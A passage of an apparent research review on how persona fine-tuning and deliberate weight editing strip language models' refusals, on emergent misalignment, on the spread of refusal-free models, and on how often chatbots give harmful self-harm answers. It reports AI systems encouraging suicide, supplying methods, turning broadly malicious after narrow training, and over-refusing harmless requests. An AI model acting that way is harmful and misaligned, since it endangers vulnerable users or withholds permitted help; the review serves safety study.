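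SaRFT's refusal rates were even higher with LoRA, reaching 93.55% in Llama. Another method kept slightly more refusals in the LoRA tests of both Llama (93.76%) and Gemma, although Zhao and colleagues say that SaRFT consistently outperforms other methods. The other method's characters were less convincing, so SaRFT may still be the better compromise for someone who wants both refusals and a convincing persona.

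To test how much the careful selection of examples contributes, the researchers replaced the risky examples with the same number of randomly chosen ones and applied the same restraint. Llama then refused 82.86%. Restraining the model on an arbitrary part of the dialogue therefore produced about 70% of SaRFT's improvement over ordinary training. Selection added the remaining four points, a useful gain but a smaller one than the paper's emphasis on it suggests.

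SaRFT also works only if whoever trains the character uses it. A small developer who downloads a model and fine-tunes it on some dialogue will, by default, get the usual weakening of refusals.

### When narrow training spreads

A model that has lost its refusals answers dangerous requests it should decline. Worse, some fine-tuning makes a model hostile or harmful even when the request is harmless. Researchers call this emergent misalignment when the training was on a narrow subject. In the first example, Betley and others trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model began giving malicious replies to unrelated questions.

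The distinction matters for companion chatbots because a person in distress may never ask for a method. A reply that encourages despair can harm them even if the chatbot would still refuse to describe one.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) connected this behaviour to personas. The OpenAI researchers compared models' activations before and after the harmful training, breaking the activations down into simpler features. Several of the features that changed corresponded to misaligned characters. One, which they called a toxic persona, controlled the bad behaviour most strongly and could predict whether a model would show it. Emergent misalignment also appeared in models that had never had safety training, so it can't be just the loss of refusals.

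In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), models trained on replies that showed a particular bad disposition became more broadly misaligned than models trained on incorrect advice. They also kept most of their abilities. This fits the poor results of the villains above, although those characters came from ordinary role-play data. Su and colleagues also found that a disposition could stay inactive until a matching persona prompt triggered it, so a developer who tests a fine-tuned model without the finished app's prompt could miss the problem.

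Such a model probably doesn't just switch to an evil character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites a study in which distance from the average of the training data, measured before fine-tuning, predicted harmful responses afterwards. The pattern was different when researchers prompted a model to be evil. If both methods had merely switched on the same persona, the patterns should have matched.

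Text-only tests can also underestimate how far the damage has spread. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained Gemma 3 4B, a small model that accepts images, on pictures of faces paired with racist replies. They then asked it about unrelated subjects and had another model score the answers for misalignment from 0 to 100, keeping the worst of three answers to each question. The average score was 70.71 with images of ordinary scenes, up from about 1 before training, and 41.19 with text alone. Many companion apps let users send photographs, so a developer who tests only text may miss the more severe misalignment that appears with images.

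These studies differ on how easily a model recovers. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples. Gulati and Raval found that further training on harmless replies greatly reduced the misalignment but didn't eliminate it. The studies used different models, data and scoring, so it's unclear which result is more typical.

Most of this research used training data that was harmful or deliberately wrong, so its findings apply more to a cruel or manipulative character than to a cheerful pilot. Gulati and Raval found substantial damage when only a tenth of their data was harmful. A large collection of romantic role-play could plausibly contain as large a share of jealousy, threats or coercion, but that content would not necessarily have the same effect as racist captions.

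### Where the damage appears

Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals seems to leave much of its ability to recognise danger intact, so repairing the refusals may not require teaching that ability from scratch. Lee and colleagues studied six open-weight models that had lost most of their refusals after deliberately harmful training, and found that the models' activations still differed between harmful and harmless requests. The pre-trained models behind three of them separated the two kinds of request almost as well, which suggests that this recognition came from pre-training and never depended on refusal training.

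The signal had shifted, however, so a cut-off that separated harmful from harmless requests in the original model often misclassified them in the damaged one. The order of the scores was mostly intact, as with a thermometer that reads ten degrees too low but still shows which days are warmer.

Lee and colleagues also found a depth in each network at which restoring the original model's activations brought refusals back, so the layers above that point could still produce a refusal when given the right input. Freezing the layers below it during the harmful training did not prevent the loss of refusals, and the damage appeared in later layers instead. Freezing did help when only a few harmful examples had slipped into the data, which is the more likely situation for a developer training a persona.

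Lee and colleagues didn't train personas, but an experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports the same conclusion for role-play. They applied a method called ROSE to Llama after ordinary role-play training. ROSE adjusts the choice of each word as the model answers, without changing the weights. The average refusal rate rose from 72.97% to 94.48%, almost the original level, so the trained characters must have kept most of their underlying ability to refuse. But ROSE also removed more than half of the improvement in role-play, and a downloaded copy refuses this way only if the person running it also runs ROSE.

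### Companion chatbots and self-harm

AdvBench is a general collection of 520 blunt, harmful requests, which have little in common with a message from someone who is frightened, drunk or ashamed. The 95 characters also answered each request with no prior conversation. The largest model Zhao and colleagues used had nine billion parameters, and they acknowledge that larger models may behave differently. A fall of 24 points on AdvBench is a good reason to expect some loss of refusals about self-harm, but it doesn't show how large that loss would be.

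Tests of finished companion apps come closer to real use. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each with simulated users who were thinking about or planning suicide. Most of the researchers worked for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government regulator. They tested Replika, three Character.AI characters and four general-purpose chatbots, and used a language model to flag harmful behaviour in the replies. The companion apps averaged 15.1 flags per conversation, compared with 5.0 for the general-purpose chatbots.

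The difference also appeared when the simulated users were planning suicide. In 170 of 240 such conversations, a companion app glorified or normalised suicide, encouraged a further step towards it, or supplied harmful methods or instructions. About a third of the 170 contained all three, so at least 58 of the 240 conversations, or roughly one in four, included methods or instructions.

Persona training probably doesn't explain all of this. The three Character.AI characters, a best friend, a bully and a therapist, all ran on the same underlying model. Five or more flags appeared in 85.0% of the friend's conversations, 86.7% of the bully's and 92.5% of the therapist's. Changing the character made little difference, so the cause probably lies in something the three share, which could be the model's training, the app's instructions or another part of the product. Grok 4.3, a general-purpose chatbot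 tested without a companion character, reached 82.5%. Liao and colleagues say their data can't separate these causes. The exact rates are also uncertain, because the six experts who approved the definitions of harmful behaviour didn't check the judge's labels on the conversations.

Other tests have the same difficulty. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) analysed 1,674 simulated dialogues with Replika and found that the chatbot frequently mirrored or normalised what users disclosed about self-harm, but the study looked at the finished product. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight models, with self-harm as one of 13 categories, but created their companion characters through prompts rather than fine-tuning.

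None of these three studies compares a companion fine-tune with the model it was made from. To measure the effect of persona training, a researcher would have to test both models on the same self-harm conversations, with the same system prompt, and count harmful answers as well as refusals.

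## Deliberate removal of refusals and the spread of the resulting models

Some people deliberately remove a model's refusals by retraining the model or editing its weights. Either way, the model keeps what it learned in pre-training. Removal used to take expertise, but NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that free software can now do it within minutes, and that a cheap laptop is enough. *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 article on a counter-terrorism benchmark, argues that every open-weight model is probably vulnerable.

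Most of the resulting models still decline some requests, although they are described as refusal-free. For *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) sent 55 harmful requests to each of 84 models without safeguards. The replies to 69% of the requests contained no stock refusal phrase, compared with 23% for models that still had their safeguards. The 11 categories of request included physical harm, but there is no separate figure for self-harm. In a similar test, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found that 20 modified models complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models.

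### How many there are

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by the AI security company 10a Labs, covers Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Between January 2024 and March 2026, people uploaded 3,471 original models whose refusals someone had deliberately removed. They also uploaded 8,164 repackaged copies of such models, about 2.4 for each original, and 547 merges, which blend the weights of several models.

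Software that automated the editing appeared in late 2025. People uploaded an average of about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before that, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. They used the new software to make a little over half of the later models, or roughly 180 a month, which would account for about three-quarters of the increase. The rest of the increase suggests that the use of other methods was growing too, although for a fifth of all the originals there is no indication of how they were made.

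These figures are less exact than they look. 10a Labs had an AI model sort 17,727 search results in a single pass and didn't measure how often it was wrong.

Other counts differ widely. Lin and colleagues started with models they knew lacked safeguards and found more through the family links between models. Sokhansanj searched names, tags and descriptions for keywords. NPR gives the number of models altered by one weight-editing method, and CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports a count by Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit.

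| Source | Period or date | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Originals with refusals deliberately removed | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Originals, copies and merges | 12,182 |
| Lin and colleagues | March 2022 to July 2025 | All models without safeguards, including copies | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | 2025 | Repositories matching keywords, including "roleplay" | 8,608 |
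| NPR | May 2026 | Models altered by one method | over 6,000 |
| CBS News | September 2026 | Repositories advertising a lack of safeguards | over 29,000 |

Most of the difference between 3,471 and 11,598 comes from copies. Nearly three-quarters of the models that Lin and colleagues found were compressed versions of others. Excluding those and the merges leaves about 2,200. At 10a Labs' monthly average, there would have been just under 2,000 originals by the end of October 2025, so the two surveys' counts roughly match for the period before automation.

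They define the models differently, however. Lin and colleagues included any model without safeguards, even if it had never had refusals to remove. Their list therefore includes pre-trained models such as GPT-J, which is the model behind the Eliza chatbot and had 5.9 million downloads. Ten models, several of them pre-trained, account for nearly half of the downloads in their survey, so the total greatly overstates demand for models with their refusals removed. Sokhansanj also points out that one user may download the same model many times, so the number of downloads isn't the number of users.

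NPR's figure covers only one method but exceeds 10a Labs' count of originals made by all methods up to March, so it probably includes repackaged copies. NPR reported about 600 models of this kind for 2024, so their number had increased roughly tenfold.

The newest count, 29,000, is based on how uploaders advertise their models. Two months earlier, more than 6,500 models carried one of three common tags for missing safeguards (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). The number is unlikely to have more than quadrupled in two months. A search of advertising text finds more models than a search for three tags, including some that nobody has tested.

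### Why copies outlast the original

A model is a set of files, and anyone who has downloaded them can upload them again from another account. Most people who do so first compress the files, storing each weight less precisely so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. Compression doesn't bring refusals back. In Lin and colleagues' tests, compressed models answered 68% of harmful requests without a refusal phrase, compared with 72% for the uncompressed versions.

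Copies of a model remain online even if its creator or Hugging Face deletes the original. Each copy has its own page and owner, and works without the original. A third of the models that Lin and colleagues found on Hugging Face were also on at least one of five other platforms. People also keep copies on their own computers, which no one else can delete.

The number of copies per original varies widely around the average of 2.4. One producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, more than nine each, while everyone else's averaged fewer than two. The models most in demand are therefore the hardest to withdraw, whereas an obscure one might disappear if its only page were taken down.

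10a Labs identified at least 1,055 accounts that produced their own models with refusals removed, and only about a quarter of them also repackaged models. Three accounts made 52% of all the repackaged copies, partly through semi-automated systems that take requests from users. Removing those three accounts would affect far more models than removing three typical producers of originals.

Even so, the effect might not last. After 10a Labs collected its data, one of the three accounts disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 copies. 10a Labs says more copies of these models remain elsewhere but doesn't say how many. Stokel-Walker reports that in October 2026 Hugging Face took down a model whose maker advertised it for cyberattacks. A closely related model by the same maker stayed up, with conditions for access.

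### What people build with them

10a Labs also found 1,643 public software projects that use, recommend or default to refusal-free models. General chatbots made up 37% of them, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing tools each made up 16%. An AI classifier labelled 25% of the projects explicitly malicious and the rest ambiguous.

Lin and colleagues reached a milder conclusion about the 229 projects they found, which two people reviewed by hand. Most had benign purposes, and the team classed 14, about 6%, as malicious. Of those, eleven offered "not safe for work" role-play and three offered storytelling of the same kind. The label covers dark themes as well as sexual ones. The gap between 25% and 6% probably reflects differences in samples and definitions as much as in developers' intentions. A count of projects also misses people who download a model and talk to it privately.

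New projects became more common in mid-2025, before production surged. 10a Labs links this growth to services that made packaged models easy to run. A developer building a companion app needs only one such model, and many were already available. Of the models and copies in the survey, 41% had between three and eight billion parameters, small enough to run on many laptops.

Lin and colleagues found that only 237 models, or 2%, had descriptions or tags referring to self-harm or mental health. That category could include a model for dark role-play as well as one meant to give mental-health advice, so the figure isn't a count of models that encourage self-harm. A model in the other 98%, such as one described as a coding assistant, could still answer a question about self-harm.

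### The safety gap and model size

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, examined how much more dangerous a model becomes without its refusals. They tested instruct models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. For each model they measured how often it complied with dangerous requests about biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. They measured its knowledge separately, with harmless multiple-choice questions on related subjects, and multiplied the two results:

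effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate.

The safety gap is the increase in this number after refusals are removed. In the Llama models, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% in the smallest to about 85% in the largest. Removing refusals made little difference to accuracy, but it raised compliance with dangerous requests from fewer than 5% in most of the original models to up to 95%.

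Suppose that every model complies with 4% of requests before its refusals are removed and 90% afterwards (invented figures). The smallest model's score then rises from 0.02 to 0.50, and the largest model's from 0.03 to 0.77. Both refuse equally often before removal, so a test of the released models would not show that the largest model's score rises more.

The scores call for some caution. Each question had four possible answers, so a model that always complied but guessed at random would still score about 0.25. Choosing the right answer from a list is also easier than writing usable instructions. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overestimate the danger if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones. The increase with model size is more convincing because it appeared in both families.

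They didn't test self-harm information, so whether the gap grows with size there too is a matter of inference. It probably grows less. In their tests the growth came from larger models knowing more specialist science, and describing a method of self-harm takes far less expertise. GPT-J had only about six billion parameters, and Chai's app, which ran on it, gave methods to journalists in 2023. If small and large models know about the same amount, accuracy is a constant *a* and

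safety gap = *a* × (compliance after removal − compliance before removal).

The safety gap then depends only on how much of a model's refusal behavior someone has removed. Sokhansanj found that compliance in modified models was largely independent of size, and that some models with 14 billion parameters matched or exceeded the compliance of versions with 70 billion. On this reasoning, removing refusals from a model small enough to run on a laptop could produce most of the safety gap for self-harm.

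Model size may still matter in ways that a multiple-choice test can't detect. A larger model might stay in character more consistently, remember more of what a user has confided and sound more caring. Any of these could make a harmful reply more persuasive, even if it contained the same information as a smaller model's.

### The case for removing refusals

People who make refusal-free models tend to describe them as tools. The developer of one widely used removal program told NPR that a language model is an information system "akin to a search engine". He told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals only "turns a model into an answering machine".

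He objects more broadly that a few large companies decide what is acceptable, which he thinks creates "a stifling intellectual climate". He also argues that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, existing power structures will become permanent. On this view, an adult should be able to decide what to ask a program running on their own computer.

People also remove refusals for practical reasons. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests, as the older Llama models did when asked to rate offensive texts. Lin and colleagues identified 1,390 models intended for professional work such as coding, medicine and cybersecurity, where ordinary questions are more likely to trigger a refusal. Security researchers need to reproduce attacks to defend against them, and police may want to simulate a terrorist's planning. SC Media reported that by September 2026 a company was selling online access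 to refusal-free models, partly by promising that defenders could "move as fast as possible".

People also remove refusals so that models will help them write fiction. In Lin and colleagues' survey, the descriptions of more than 2,000 models mention adult storytelling. A novelist writing honestly about a suicidal character could meet the same refusals as someone writing erotica.

Privacy is a weaker argument for removing refusals. Dombrowski and colleagues count it among the benefits of open weights, because people who run a model themselves needn't send their conversations to a company. But someone who wants to talk privately about suicidal thoughts gets that privacy from running the model locally, whether or not its refusals have been removed.

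False refusals are a stronger reason for removal, but it is a crude remedy because it also makes the model less likely to decline a request from someone in danger. A model that could tell such a request from the novelist's would serve the novelist almost as well. Until such models are common, some people will reasonably prefer a model that answers some requests it should decline over one that refuses harmless requests.

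Researchers are also divided. Andrew Arditi, whose work on the refusal direction helped make weight editing possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". Hugging Face said it moderates content that breaks its rules, but warned that some of Tech Against Terrorism's proposals could undermine open research, according to Yeni Şafak's *Most AI models fail terrorism safety tests*.

### Whether it matters that the information is available elsewhere

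The comparison with a search engine also suggests that a refusal does little more than inconvenience someone who can find the same information on a web page. Models learn about self-harm from existing text, much of it public.

This is a good objection to treating refusal training as a way to keep information secret, but inconvenience can still protect people. Guidance for helping a suicidal person recommends reducing their access to lethal means, which would make little sense if only complete unavailability helped. A refusal might similarly help during a crisis even if a determined person could get past it, though how often it does is unknown.

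Ease of access to the models also matters. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he told Stokel-Walker that distributing finished models to everyone goes further. A distressed person who would never edit a model's weights might well use a companion app built on a model whose safeguards have already been removed.

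Unlike a web page, a chatbot can also adapt its answer to what someone has said about their life, respond to their doubts and keep the conversation going. If it has a persona, the answer may seem to come from a friend or partner. Samuel Hunter, who studies terrorism at a research centre in Nebraska, told NPR that he was more worried by chatbots egging people on than by the information they provide. He had seen altered models respond to violent plans with bubbly enthusiasm, and imagined the effect on someone with no other social connection.

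Tech Against Terrorism found that a self-identified Nazi had taken a model with its refusals removed, given it a persona and sold access to it (LBC, *'Nazi coach on call'*). Adam Hadley, who runs the nonprofit, feared its effect on "a vulnerable teenager". The group found no other evidence of extremist use, so the case shows that such use is possible but not that it is common.

Hunter and Hadley were discussing violence, but tests of companion apps on simulated suicidal users give their argument some support, since the apps' harmful replies included encouragement as well as methods. Unlike a chatbot, a web page that encourages suicide can't respond when the reader hesitates. No study discussed here compares outcomes for people who get the same information from a web page and from a chatbot they trust, so the size of the difference is unknown.

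## How often harmful answers recur

A chatbot that refuses a request for a self-harm method may answer the same request when asked again. Most chatbots pick each token partly at random from the model's probabilities, so the same message can lead to many different replies, and a single test shows only one of them.

"How often harmful answers recur" can mean three things: how often a single request gets a harmful answer, how likely at least one harmful answer becomes when someone repeats the request, and how often harmful answers return after the developer has tried to fix the problem. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

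### Repeating a request

If each try fails with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, then

chance of at least one failure in *n* tries = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The part in brackets is the chance that one try is safe, and raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* tries are safe. With a failure rate of 2%, the chance that 50 tries are all safe is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The chance of at least one failure is therefore about 64%.

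If each try has a 2% chance of failure, 50 tries produce one failure on average, but some sets of 50 contain two or three and others contain none. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) confuse this kind of average with a guarantee in a footnote to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. A million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, produce one harmful answer a day on average, but the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%.

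The same arithmetic applies to replies within a conversation. In the companion-app tests by Liao and colleagues, roughly one in four of the 20-turn conversations with simulated users who were planning suicide included methods or instructions. If the replies had been independent, a failure rate of 1.4% per reply would have produced that result.

Replies in one conversation aren't independent, though, because a refusal or a harmful answer probably makes another of the same kind more likely. The formula fits better when someone starts a new conversation each time or asks the app to regenerate its reply.

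### What an average can hide

Suppose two models each give harmful answers 2% of the time on a test of 50 requests. In the first model, every request carries the same 2% risk. In the second, one request always gets a harmful answer and the other 49 never do. Someone who picks a request at random and repeats it 50 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer from the first model but only a 2% chance from the second, where repeating a request never changes the outcome.

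OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.1 came close to this second pattern. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) asked seven models 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, and had another language model judge whether each reply answered directly. Clinicians had put six of the questions in the highest of five risk categories. GPT-5.1 answered those six directly in 82 of 600 replies (13.7%), but 81 of the 82 were replies to the same question.

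The chance of getting at least one direct answer after asking a question five times was almost 100% for one question, about 5% for another, and too small to detect for the other four. The average across the six is about 17%. If every question had carried the same 13.7% risk each time it was asked, the chance would have been 52% for each.

When requests differ in how often they draw harmful answers, putting the average rate into the formula always overstates the risk of repeating a typical request and understates the risk of repeating the worst ones. A useful test therefore reports results for each request as well as the average.

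### What a clean test allows

A test without failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians usually set the chance of seeing no failures at 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded, and the result is called the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit is about 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but a model that fails 1% of the time would still pass all 300 trials in about one of every 20 such tests.

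The limit also applies only to the kind of trial the testers ran, so 300 repeats of one request reveal little about a different request. Stamatis and colleagues saw no direct answers in 600 replies to six questions. The limit was 0.5% for all six questions together but 3% for each question, because each had only 100 tries.

Very small tests give imprecise estimates. If Insider's one-in-three rate of warnings in the Eliza app came from just three prompts, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

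### How stable refusals are in open-weight models

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave each of 876 harmful requests 20 times to each of four open-weight instruct models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The runs differed in random numbers and in temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects word choice. A language model labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label.

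Larsen scored the stability of each request as

stability = (runs with the most common label) ÷ 20.

A request with 18 refusals and two partial answers scores 0.9. The 15 requests about self-harm were the most stable group. They averaged 0.990, and none fell below 0.8, Larsen's cut-off for an unstable request. Requests for copyrighted text averaged 0.568. Larsen suggests that refusal training gives models clearer guidance about self-harm than about copyright.

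That is encouraging, but with only 15 requests tested, up to 18% of similar requests could be unstable even though none of these were. The stability score also doesn't distinguish a model that always refuses from one that always complies. The requests were blunt ones from standard test collections, and Larsen sorted them into groups by keyword, so they probably didn't include messages that expressed despair indirectly.

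In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests whose labels changed rose from 5.1% at the lowest temperature to 23.6% at the highest. Across the models, however, full compliance was least common at the highest temperature, possibly because the answers were less coherent.

Larsen recommends trying each request at least three times. In Llama, a single answer matched the most common label 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three matched it 95.1% of the time. This is good advice for finding out what a model usually does, but the usual answer is the wrong thing to measure when a rare one could lead to someone's death. If a request gets 18 refusals and two harmful answers, its most common label is still "refusal". If a model gives a harmful answer 2% of the time, three tries have only a 6% chance of producing one.

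Angell and colleagues looked for rarer failures by sampling 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests, none of which contained a jailbreak. They sampled from five open-weight instruct models and scored the answers with a judge model trained to rate harmful content. For comparison, they recorded the answer each model gives when it always picks the most probable token.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when the model always picks the most probable token | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
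|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

So a model that seems to fail on one request in 60 can have some chance of failing on three in four. The ranking of models can change too. Llama 3.1 8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen at first, but on more after 1,000 samples.

The right-hand column counts a request even if only one of its 10,000 answers was harmful, so it isn't the rate of harmful answers. Hardly anyone asks the same thing 10,000 times, but millions of people asking once each could still encounter such answers. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can make mistakes, and the column is sensitive to them. If the judge wrongly flagged safe answers at a rate of one in 10,000, it would wrongly flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests. Olmo's much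 lower figure suggests that the judge made fewer mistakes than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but some requests in the table may be counted only because of the judge's mistakes.

Taking 10,000 samples for every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues also tested a shortcut called importance sampling. They drew answers from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then corrected for the alteration:

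estimated failure rate = (1/*k*) × Σ [*p*_original(*x*) / *p*_altered(*x*)] × *h*(*x*),

where *k* is the number of answers, and *h*(*x*) is 1 if the judge finds answer *x* harmful and 0 if not. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 answers from the altered model are harmful, and that each of them is 1,000 times less likely to come from the original. Each then counts as 0.001 of a failure, and the estimate for the original is 0.2 in 1,000, or 0.02%. In their tests, this method matched the brute-force results with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

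They used it to study how rewording a request changes the risk. Another model wrote 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests, none meant to trick the model being tested. Some changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading prejudice, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. Picking the worst exaggerates the typical effect, but someone who asks again in slightly different words may face a very different risk.

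A small number of requests can therefore account for most of the risk. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) finds that much of the risk after release often comes from the requests most likely to fail. If one request in 1,000 (an invented figure) drew a harmful answer more than half the time, a test of 100 requests would probably miss it, but 3,000 requests from the public would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

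Angell and colleagues give no separate results for self-harm. Their findings are evidence that open-weight models refuse requests with some probability rather than consistently, but they don't show how likely a model is to refuse someone asking about suicide.

### Tests with questions about suicide and self-harm

Stamatis and colleagues took their 30 questions from a study that McBain and colleagues at the RAND Corporation published in August 2025. McBain's team had put each question 100 times to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, all closed models (HealthDay, 2025). The chatbots mostly handled the lowest-risk and highest-risk questions well. Their answers to intermediate-risk questions were less consistent, according to Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025).

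Stamatis and colleagues repeated this test on newer models and added new tests. One used ten prompts about suicide and self-harm from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. They sent each prompt 100 times, then sent a second message that gave the request an innocent-sounding context. A language model judged whether each reply was potentially harmful. None of the models had a system prompt.

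| Type | Model | Direct answers, very high risk | Direct answers, high risk | Harmful first replies | Harmful second replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | DeepSeek V3 | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 29.6% |
| Open-weight | Kimi K2 | 0% | 2.4% | 12.7% | 58.1% |
| Closed | GPT-5 | 0% | 33.6% | 12.0% | 13.0% |
| Closed | GPT-5.1 | 13.7% | 78.8% | 44.0% | 54.0% |
| Closed | GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 56.2% | 29.0% | 23.0% |
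| Closed | Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 8.2% | 10.5% |
| Mental-health app | Ash | 0.2% | 0% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

For each model, the columns rest on 600, 500, 1,000 and 1,000 replies respectively.

The two open-weight models gave fewer direct answers to high-risk questions than the three GPT-5 models did. But on the second set of prompts, about one in eight of their first replies was harmful, and the rate was much higher for both after one more message. More than half of Kimi K2's second replies were harmful. An average of 12.5% over ten prompts could come mostly from one prompt that nearly always drew a harmful reply, or from ten that each did so occasionally, and the two cases would need different fixes.

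A direct answer isn't always bad, because someone who asks for advice about suicidal thoughts needs an answer. DeepSeek V3 gave direct answers to 15.6% of the medium-risk questions, all of them in reply to two questions that asked for this kind of advice.

Ash had the fewest harmful first replies by far, but it also avoided questions it should have answered. When asked for good online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, it answered directly in 25% of tries, compared with 83% for DeepSeek V3 and 84% for Kimi K2. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that some of Ash's caution may be indiscriminate. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash, so independent tests would be valuable.

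All seven models gave safe replies nearly 100% of the time on two further tests. One used plainly unsafe requests, and the other reran Schoene and Canca's July 2025 attempts to get past refusals about self-harm over several turns. Someone who ran only these tests would conclude that the problem was solved, but on a third test the same models, except Ash, gave harmful replies in 8% to 58% of cases.

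The company Mpathic worked with clinicians to test six major chatbots, most of them closed. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the chatbots mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide but had more difficulty when the risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation.

Evidence about finished apps is harder to compare because researchers have used different standards. Wojciech Pichowicz and colleagues in Poland sent simulated crisis messages to 29 chatbot apps. None responded adequately, though 15 met a looser standard for a marginal response. The other 14 were inadequate. According to Scienceline, 24 of the apps were mental-health chatbots and five were general-purpose, so the result isn't mainly about companion characters.

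None of the 29 apps was adequate. The most common error was a wrong emergency number, Pichowicz told Science in Poland. Many apps gave American numbers when the user hadn't named a country, and only slightly more than half gave the right local number when the user had. A wrong number could be disastrous for someone who tries to call, but it is a different failure from describing methods or encouraging suicide. Because the sample is small, up to about 10% of similar apps could still be adequate.

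### Whether a failure returns after a fix

Confirming a fix takes more tries than finding the failure did. If a request fails 2% of the time, a single retest will be clean 98% of the time even if the developer has changed nothing. For a 95% chance of seeing the failure again if it is still there, a tester needs

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 149 tries.

The tester should also try other wordings, because a fix for one wording may leave a close variant as dangerous as before.

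Failure rates varied widely across the three GPT-5 models. GPT-5.1 directly answered the very-high-risk question in 81 of 100 tries, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 never did. On the prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the rate of harmful first replies was 12% for GPT-5, 44% for GPT-5.1 and 29% for GPT-5.2. Differences this large aren't due to chance, so a good result for one version can't be assumed to hold for the next. They don't measure how well OpenAI repairs known failures, because Stamatis and colleagues compared ordinary releases, not a model before and after a particular fix.

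A failure can also return in a different form. Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly, but that most were still too willing to help with tasks such as farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent. Increasingly, single replies combined help and harm, for example by suggesting support while supplying what the user had asked for. Retesting only for explicit encouragement would have missed these failures.

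Copies of an open-weight model downloaded before a fix keep their original failure rates. Fine-tuning the fixed model into a new persona may bring the failure back, so the fine-tuned copy needs its own test.

### How judges and definitions change the rate

The simplest judge is a program that looks for refusal phrases. It can count a warm, safe reply as a failure, and it can count an apology followed by a method as a refusal. The mixed replies that Transluce found make the second error matter more. Sorting replies into three groups, as Zhong and Li did, avoids some of these errors.

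Language models make better judges, but they disagree with one another. Larsen had two of them label the same 35,005 answers from Llama and Qwen, and they agreed on 89.1%. They would have agreed on about 71% by chance, because most of the answers were obvious refusals. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance agreement, was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

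The disagreements were concentrated on full compliance, the most important category. One judge found full compliance in 1,955 answers (5.6%) and the other in 2,915 (8.3%), a rate about 50% higher for the same answers. Both judges found full compliance in only 1,417 answers.

A judge can also label identical answers differently. For 154 requests, Qwen 2.5 gave the same answer in all five runs at the lowest temperature, but the judge's labels varied across runs for nine of those requests. Some apparent changes in a model's refusals are therefore changes in the judge's labels.

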